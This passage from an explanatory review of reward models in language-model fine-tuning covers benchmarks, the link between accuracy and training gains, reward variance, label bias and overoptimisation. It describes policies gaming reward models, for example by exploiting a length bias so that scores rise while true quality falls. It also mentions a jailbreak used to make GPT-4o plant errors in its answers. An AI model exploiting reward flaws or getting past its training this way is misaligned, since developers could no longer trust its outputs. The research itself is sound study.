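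The test has about 12,800 pairs, so a five-point difference in the average is unlikely to be due to chance, but a one-point difference could be. Apart from ties, the five reward models with a RewardBench score rank here in exactly the reverse of their RewardBench order, though the middle three are too close for their order to mean much.

Recognising correct answers is also only part of what makes a good labeller. InternLM2-7B averaged 60% on the correctness test, yet its labels produced a policy that gained 26 points on Chatbot Arena, where many requests have no single right answer. The answers in the correctness test came from four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the policy in the labelling experiment was the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

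### RM-Bench

Another way to make benchmark pairs more realistic is to keep the two answers nearly identical except for an error. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

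RM-Bench has 1,327 items on chat, safety, mathematics and code, and GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect. For chat, they made GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own good answers by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training. People then checked both versions.

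The benchmark includes each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per item. The styles match in the three "normal" comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the "easy" ones, and the wrong answer does in the "hard" ones.

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which had the highest average of those tested, scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics it scored 28.4%, so it usually preferred a wrong solution with elaborate presentation to a correct one with plainer presentation. The same reward model scores 92.5 on RewardBench, but a strong model's better content there often comes with more polished style, so readers can't tell from the score whether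 the reward model detected the content or the style.

RM-Bench's pairs thus have narrower quality gaps than the older pairs, and a reward model can no longer pick the better answer by recognising which model wrote it. Safety is an exception, because one answer refuses a request and the other complies, which is easy to see. The Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety, and its average falls from 70.1% over all four subjects to 61.5% when safety is excluded.

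The benchmark does not measure how large a reward model's errors are on another policy's answers. A reward model might judge GPT-4o's answers well but misjudge those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The errors planted in the chat items may also differ from the mistakes a policy makes on its own, which are often vaguer than a single wrong word.

Liu and colleagues checked whether RM-Bench predicts the results of PPO, using four reward models that Ai2 had trained on different datasets and the policies trained with those reward models. The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance on mathematics, coding and safety was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few reward models, neither figure differs significantly from zero. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, saying that code answers tend to share one style. However,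 being free to choose a measure for each subject makes a high correlation easier to get.

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, RM-Bench scores did not identify the best of several similar reward models. Malik and colleagues list RM-Bench scores for eight strong reward models built from the same Tulu family as the policy. The scores range only from 65.9 to 69.1, and the reward model used to train the best policy has the lowest. The policies also differed by little more than a point, so these results provide little evidence about how useful RM-Bench is for choosing among more varied candidates.

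### Testing on the policy's own answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the policy's own answers predicts training results better than accuracy on benchmark answers, as it should if the mismatch between the two sets of answers is the problem. They found no consistent improvement.

They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each one, so that some learned from much noisier data than others. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They optimised it with best-of-1,280 and with PPO without any penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each combination they calculated

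$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised with the imperfect reward model, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is the policy optimised with the gold reward itself. A value of 1 means that the imperfect reward model did no damage, and a negative value means that the policy got worse.

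The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and this share, for different ways of measuring accuracy.

| Answers used to measure accuracy | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Answers from the policy itself | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Answers from one of three other models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.60 |

The policy's own answers gave the lowest correlation for best-of-N and the highest for PPO, but the advantage for PPO is within the margin of error. An appendix also reports a correlation of 0.48 for the original pairs under what appear to be the same PPO settings, so all these figures are uncertain.

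The design may explain why the source of the answers mattered so little. Flipping labels at random should make a reward model worse on nearly all answers. In the worked model, this is like giving one labeller more noise than another everywhere, so the labellers rank in the same order on any set of answers. Public reward models differ in their training data and underlying language models, so their strengths are less uniform. Wen and colleagues also compared reward models trained on different amounts of data, without flipped labels. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well for these models than for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

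They call the link between accuracy and outcome weak, although correlations of 0.6 to 0.75 are fairly high. Random flipping produces reward models that range from good to poor, which makes a correlation easier to find than it would be among the top models on a leaderboard.

Other choices in how to measure accuracy had clearer effects. Accuracy predicted outcomes best for PPO when the test paired some of the best answers with middling ones, while pairing middling answers with poor ones worked better for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model scores very good answers more often. Replacing the test prompts with paraphrases weakened the correlation between accuracy and outcomes for PPO but hardly affected it for best-of-N. Measuring accuracy on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66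 for best-of-N and to 0.67 for PPO.

Matching the prompts is not enough either. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on preference data for the prompts they used for training, and judged the policies by the same gold reward. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was still below 0.4 for each of their four policies. Versions of accuracy that take the policy's own scores into account usually correlated more strongly with improvement, but also stayed below 0.4.

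### How accuracy changes during training

A test before training covers only the answers that the policy writes at the start. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured how a reward model's accuracy changed during training. The policy repeatedly wrote two answers, a reward model trained on 50,000 labelled pairs labelled one as better, and the policy learned from the pair with DPO. Singhal and colleagues could check these labels at every stage because they used small language models on artificial tasks with a known true reward, such as fitting as many words from a list as possible into a short text. On most tasks the reward model became less accurate at ranking the policy's answers as training continued, and at some points its accuracy was about 50%, no better than a coin toss.

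In the worked model, accuracy can fall to 50% in two ways. The policy's answers may become nearly indistinguishable, or the reward model may make larger errors on unfamiliar answers. As a remedy, Singhal and colleagues collected a few new correct labels during training, mostly for pairs that the reward model scored similarly, and updated the reward model with them. Its accuracy on the artificial tasks then held up or improved. This suggests that unfamiliarity was the main cause, because new labels would have helped less if the answers had simply become too alike.

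Updating also improved accuracy on a more realistic task, which used a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy and the reward model Eurus-RM-7B as the gold reward. The improvement came mainly early in training and was smaller than on the artificial tasks.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to update a reward model without new labels. It retrains the reward model on the original pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to write. For a pair of answers $a$ and $b$, the weight is

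$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(b \mid x)}$$

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against reference summaries, measured by the gold reward, from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%.

Much of that improvement probably came from a second change. After each round, the method also penalises the policy for moving away from its most recent version instead of from the starting model. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also nearly equal in practice. Because they can vary widely, the language model experiments raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. The result supports retraining the reward model and resetting the penalty, but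 is weaker evidence that the weighting works.

Training a reward model on the policy's own answers from the start can also help. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward model trained on pairs of answers from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with one trained on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 judged which answer in each pair was better. After GRPO, the policy had a win rate of 26.8% with the reward model trained on its own answers and 22.4% with the other, and it also scored higher on HealthBench, a medical test. Training on both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve the HealthBench score. *Chasing the Tail* suggests that the additional pairs taught the reward model surface features that GPT-4.1, which also judged the final answers, favours. The benefit of using the policy's own answers is consistent with the penalty that Malik and colleagues found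 for reward models built from a different starting model. In both cases, a reward model's closeness to the policy seems to matter in addition to its general skill.

A reward model can stay reliable on a policy's own answers during training, at least in short runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested one on 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote during 100 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. The reward model reads a solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. Its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a generative judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. It also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than the judge did at every level of difficulty, and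 its errors did not grow as training went on.

Both authors work for FuturixAI, the company that built the reward model. The policy also changed much less than in the artificial tasks of Singhal and colleagues. Its score on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached after training with the reference answers.

The choice of prompts affected the reward model's reliability more than the length of training did. On the 1,758 training problems that the policy mostly failed at the start, the reward model gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Training on these problems alone raised the MATH500 score by 1.9 points.

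## Score gaps, ties and harmless errors

Ranking accuracy does not measure how far apart two scores are or how often the policy writes the answers being compared. Both matter in reinforcement learning, so a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model, and an inaccurate model's errors can be harmless.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton University worked out the effect of score gaps mathematically in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Their central quantity is reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ whose answers score $\bar r(x)$ on average, it is

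$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The second form is easier to picture. The variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because answers the policy almost never writes barely affect it.

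Low variance makes learning slow. Suppose the average reward on some prompt has to rise by a fixed amount. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time this takes is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and the average runs over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score, and the reward model's accuracy does not appear in it. The proof starts from a known fact about language models, that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training began, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, which rules this out.

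A policy can therefore improve more slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct one reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The accurate model's scores all lie within a tiny interval, so the true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. The policy moves quickly to the good answer, and the wrong order of the others makes little difference. The policy must already produce the good answer sometimes, because training takes longer the rarer that answer is at the start.

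Which reward model works best also depends on the policy. Suppose two answers, $a$ and $b$, are equally good. One reward model gives $a$ the top score and everything else the bottom score, and another does the same for $b$. A policy that sometimes writes $a$ but almost never $b$ learns quickly from the model that rewards $a$. It learns almost nothing from the model that rewards $b$, which gives nearly all of its answers the same score. The result is reversed for a policy that writes $b$ but not $a$. This might partly explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models improved a Tulu policy so little, although larger errors on that policy's answers would have had the same effect.

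These theorems show that such reward models can exist, not that the ones on leaderboards behave this way. At almost any accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. In best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The theorems also assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a few sampled answers. The two comparisons between reward models assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer.

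### A worked example

In the simplified policy, each answer's adjustable number is called its logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, so an answer gets a strong push if it is common and scores far from the average. If $r_G$ is the true reward and $\bar r_G$ its average, the true reward at first changes at the rate

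$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r_G(y) - \bar r_G\big)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

The table applies this to two invented sets of scores for three answers. One set ranks all three correctly, and the other puts the worst answer above the middling one.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Correctly ranked scores | Effect on true reward | Misranked scores | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
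| Best | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 1 | 0.0572 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −1 | −0.0243 |
| Worst | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0 | −0.0175 |
| *Total* | | | | 0.0020 | | 0.0154 |

The misranked scores raise the true reward about eight times as fast at the first step. They push the middling answer down and the worst answer slightly up, both of which do harm, but their strong push for the best answer outweighs that harm.

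Rescaling would reverse this result. The correctly ranked scores are the true rewards plus one, divided by 100. Multiplying them by 100 makes training with them about 13 times as fast as with the misranked scores. Dividing each set by its own standard deviation, much as GRPO does, makes it more than 11 times as fast. Since developers routinely normalise scores, small scores alone don't make a reward model a poor teacher in practice.

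A reward model may separate answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others, and normalising its scores with a single scaling factor leaves that imbalance in place. GRPO removes the imbalance by rescaling the scores for each prompt separately, but if the small gaps are mostly noise, this amplifies the noise. Razin and colleagues report that multiplying the scores did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

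### Testing the theorems on language models

Razin and colleagues tested the effect of variance on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that they had first trained to imitate example answers. ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, and varied the share of prompts whose answers Pythia had written. The remaining prompts came with answers from UltraFeedback, which other models had written. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which keeps the order of the answers but makes the gaps between their scores a thousand times smaller.

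| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

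They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale and trained the policy with RLOO three times for each one. The squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Even ArmoRM raised it more slowly than one of its imperfect copies during the first couple of epochs. In longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall. The accurate models also reached a given gold reward with less change to the policy.

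Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM itself, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28, and the average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In four repeats with a smaller policy, some of which also changed the policy's earlier training, the gold reward or the normalisation, the correlation for variance fell to between 0.26 and 0.41. With only six reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero, so variance's correlation with the rise in gold reward was significant only in the main experiment. Variance more reliably predicted how fast the reward model's own score rose, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98.

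The negative figure for accuracy comes largely from the squeezed model, which nobody would build in practice. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers decrease together, so we can't tell from their results which one matters. Normalising rewards separately for each prompt, as GRPO does, would have undone most of the squeeze, but this part of the study used only RLOO.

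A second experiment used four public reward models and six policies. ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward, and the table shows the average increase in that reward after two epochs of RLOO. The first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
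| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score gave the largest gain for four of the six policies, although its lead on one of the four is within the noise. Rank was a fair guide among reward models whose scores spanned 25 points, but there were clear exceptions. For Llama-3.2-1B, a reward model that scored 74.5 gave the largest gain. For Pythia-1B, the top-ranked model came third with RLOO, and with GRPO its gain was 0.067, about half the 0.131 from the model ranked just below it.

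Reward variance would have been a worse guide than rank. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but never gave the largest gain. With Llama-3.2-3B, its own score rose by 0.87 while the gold reward rose by only 0.24. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance for every policy, yet it gave the largest gain for Pythia-1B. A reward model needs enough variance for the policy to learn, but beyond that, its accuracy on the policy's answers determines whether the learning is useful.

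### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Shang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later asked which ranking errors matter. They start from the rate in the worked example, $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$. An answer gains much probability only if it scores above the policy's average and the policy already writes it fairly often. Two kinds of error are therefore harmless. If a poor answer's score is too high but below the policy's average, training still makes the policy less likely to write it. And if the policy almost never writes an answer, a wrong score for it barely affects training.

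The guarantee for rare answers holds only for a limited amount of training, because the rarity it requires increases exponentially with training time. It is therefore consistent with the warning that reinforcement learning can eventually make a rare, overrated answer the policy's usual reply.

An error can even help, because a correct score for a mediocre answer can trap the policy. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. The average reward at the start is zero, so the best answer's logit rises at the rate $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre answer's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, eight times as fast. Since probabilities must add up to one, the best answer at first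 becomes less likely. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and stalls there, because once it writes almost nothing else, its rewards hardly vary and it has little to learn from.

When Shang and colleagues wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the average score dropped to −0.9 and only the best answer was above it. The policy then moved straight towards the best answer. By the formula in the worked example, the true reward falls slightly at first, while the policy abandons the mediocre answer. The benefit comes later, so a short training run might miss it. The initial reward variance is 0.82 with the correct scores and 0.19 with the wrong one, so choosing the higher variance would have been a mistake here.

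Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can become arbitrarily long as the best answer becomes rarer, but the guaranteed relative effect grows slowly. If $p$ is the best answer's starting probability, the time to reach it grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct scores and at most as fast as $p^{-1}$ with the error. The best answer must therefore be about 8,000 times rarer to double the proven ratio between the two times. The result also assumes that the answers have nothing in common. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the mediocre answer can help the model learn the best one, so a low score for the mediocre answer may be harmful.

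They tested the idea on real language models by adding two checkable instructions to each prompt, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the policy at the start, partial credit could leave it following only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-1.7B learned both instructions in about half of the runs. In the other half it learned neither, because it too rarely followed both by chance. For some other pairs, policies easily learned both instructions with partial credit, so mediocre answers don't always trap the policy.

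The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which leads to overoptimisation. Giving a common bad answer a middling score can also do harm, because that answer then holds the policy back as a mediocre answer would.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to change the definition of ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version forgives a ranking error when all the worse answers score below the policy's average:

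$$\text{HAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{S} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_{k \le K} r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{ r(x,y^+),\; \bar r(x) \big\} \Big\}$$

Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt score 2.0 on average, and the reward model scores the better benchmark answer 1.2 and the worse one 1.5. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would steer the policy away from both answers. If the worse answer had scored 2.3, it would be an error under both measures. Shang and colleagues estimate the average by sampling ten answers per prompt from the policy. Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient, since it doesn't penalize a reward model for scoring an excellent answer below the average.

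The experiment tested both measures with 13 public reward models, each used to train four policies with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. Scores were standardised in every batch, so differences in overall scale cannot explain the results. ArmoRM's scores provided the gold reward and determined which answers counted as better in the accuracy measurements. Both measures correlated only weakly with the gain in gold reward, and for some policies the correlation was negative.

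The table gives rank correlations calculated from their results for each reward model. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the top-ranked reward model on each measure, or the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware | Loss, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
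| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy picked the best reward model for both Llama policies, but it did worse than ordinary accuracy for OLMo. It made no difference for Qwen because hardly any errors counted as harmless. Qwen is a base model, and its answers score so low that almost no benchmark answer falls below their average. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to differ significantly from zero, and none of the correlations here does.

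The top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, with a score of 84.1, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the second-smallest gain among the 13 reward models, while RM-Gemma-2B, which scores 30.6, gave it the second-largest. In the single-run comparisons judged by GPT-4, RM-Gemma-2B also gave this policy the highest win rate, 77%, and OffsetBias, the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy, gave it the lowest, 65%.

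A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy it is used to train. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, a small reward model, had 83% accuracy on the training prompts, the sixth highest of the 13. It gave OLMo the largest gain of any reward model, but it badly damaged Qwen and ruined Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which won fewer than 1% of comparisons with its own starting version. Accuracy on the training prompts did not predict the damage, though the model's RewardBench 2 score of 39.0, the second lowest in the group, might have put a developer off.

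The correlations also depend heavily on the gold reward. When Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with the RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct rose to 0.76 for accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. However, the five largest gains all came from other reward models in the same Skywork series. Models from one developer probably share preferences, which would raise their accuracy and measured gains when one of them is the gold reward. For the same reason, using ArmoRM as the gold reward could understate the Skywork models' accuracy and gains.

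### Ties

A tie is a score gap of zero, and generative judges produce many ties when they can answer only true or false. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. The judges checked each answer to a medical or scientific question against criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. With four equally weighted criteria, true/false verdicts allow five different rewards, while ratings allow 41.

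The policies were two small Qwen models, trained with GRPO on eight answers per question. GRPO treats tied answers the same, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which all eight tie. Zhang and colleagues defined the tie rate as the share of answer pairs in a group with identical rewards. If six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 54%. With true/false verdicts, tie rates ranged from 26% to 38%, and between 3% and 8% of groups tied completely. Using ratings instead of verdicts lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

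A stronger model graded the trained policies on four tests. Ratings gave the better result in 10 of 16 comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least 10 almost a quarter of the time. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of about one point on a 100-point scale. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, they did better in only three of eight.

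Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their decisions with those of three stronger models. With the small judge, ratings agreed with the stronger models more often than true/false verdicts did in three of four settings. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings agreed less often in all four, yet this was the judge with which they helped the policy most. The comparison of accuracy is rough, because ratings earn partial credit for being close and true/false verdicts don't.

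Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that ratings help because fewer answers tie, but their other results show that this can't be the whole explanation. With the small judge, ratings also reduced ties, yet the policies mostly did no better. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B gave true/false verdicts on medical questions without first writing a critique. For one policy, the tie rate rose from 35% to 69%, and 39% of groups tied completely. The policy still scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the judge wrote critiques first. Apparently, a policy can lose much of its training signal to ties before its scores fall.

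### Why this does not explain bad DPO labels

DPO uses only the order of the two answers in a pair, so the variance theorems alone do not explain why some top-ranked reward models produce poor DPO labels. Razin and colleagues leave open which qualities of a reward model matter for methods such as DPO. A reward model with tiny score gaps may misorder more pairs if noise is larger than the gaps, but the harm then comes from the wrong order, which an accuracy test on the same pairs would detect.

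Score gaps can affect DPO indirectly when a developer uses them to select pairs, as AIR did, or adds them to the loss, as NVIDIA did. Ties may then help, because the developer can drop tied pairs, as AIR did. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, tied answers stay in the group and weaken the training signal.

Misordering two poor answers does little harm in reinforcement learning if both score below the policy's average. But if those two answers form a DPO pair, the policy learns to prefer the worse one, wherever the average lies. When the labeller's top-scoring answer is always the chosen one, as in the Berkeley experiment, mistakes among the lower-ranked answers can change only which answer the policy learns to reject. Pan and colleagues found that which answer is rejected matters much less than the quality of the chosen one.

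## Biases that labels pass on to the policy

Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so two labellers with the same accuracy can produce very different policies. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes with a shared cause, such as a bias towards long answers, all push the policy in the same direction.

### A labeller that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, each with a long and a short answer, and the long answer is better in exactly half of them. Two labellers each get 9,000 pairs right. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes mistakes only by choosing the long answer when the short one is better.

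| | Random mistakes | Length-biased mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Mistakes where the long answer is better | about 500 | 0 |
| Mistakes where the short answer is better | about 500 | 1,000 |
| Pairs in which the long answer is chosen | 5,000, give or take 30 | 6,000 |
| Accuracy on a benchmark where the long answer is better in 80% of pairs | 90% | 96% |

If DPO could change only length, the loss would be lowest when the policy's implied odds of a long answer beating a short one matched the odds in the labels. The random labeller gives even odds, so the policy would not change. The biased labeller gives odds of 6,000 to 4,000, or 1.5, so DPO would multiply the policy's own odds of writing a long answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is about 58 when $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that wrote long answers half of the time before training would write them 98% of the time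 afterwards.

Real training stops well before that point, and both datasets also train the policy towards quality, with odds of 9 to 1. But length is a much simpler feature than quality, so the policy may learn length first.

The last row of the table shows how a leaderboard can rank the wrong labeller higher. The biased labeller mislabels a fifth of the pairs in which the short answer is better. If the benchmark contains few such pairs, the bias lowers its score only slightly on them and even raises its accuracy on the other pairs.

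### How much random error training can absorb

Reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on data with a growing share of random labels. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when every label was random.

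Noise of this kind does not stop extra data from helping. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, trained much smaller reward models on the labels, and used those for best-of-N with N up to 8,192. In a noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones. The best gold reward still rose with the number of pairs along the same kind of curve, though the fit was slightly looser. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more data to average out. The noise was also fairly mild, because Bradley-Terry sampling mostly flips the labels of close pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm.

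Real labelling errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy and argues that such noise is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts. If so, errors may cancel out across the whole dataset but not within one kind of prompt.

Human raters can also share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts in a consistent direction because of their condition while they work. In its example, the chance that they prefer one of two equally good answers rises from 50% to 53%, which would be hard to notice in a single pair. By the calculation above, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ could use these labels to train a policy that writes the favoured answer 77% of the time.

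### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. In fine-tuning, the measure is the reward model's score. Training first raises both the score and the true quality of the answers, but past some point only the score keeps rising, an effect called overoptimisation.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root,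 two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. In both formulas, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

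Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but its quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence from the starting policy. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error alone cannot explain the downturn, because independent, bell-shaped noise only slows the rise in true quality. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a pattern that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

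The 2022 experiments took the gold reward model's judgement as the truth, so they could not capture errors in the human labels behind it. They also left open how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later derived a limit. If $M$ is the number of labelled pairs, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality and $p$ the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

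$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

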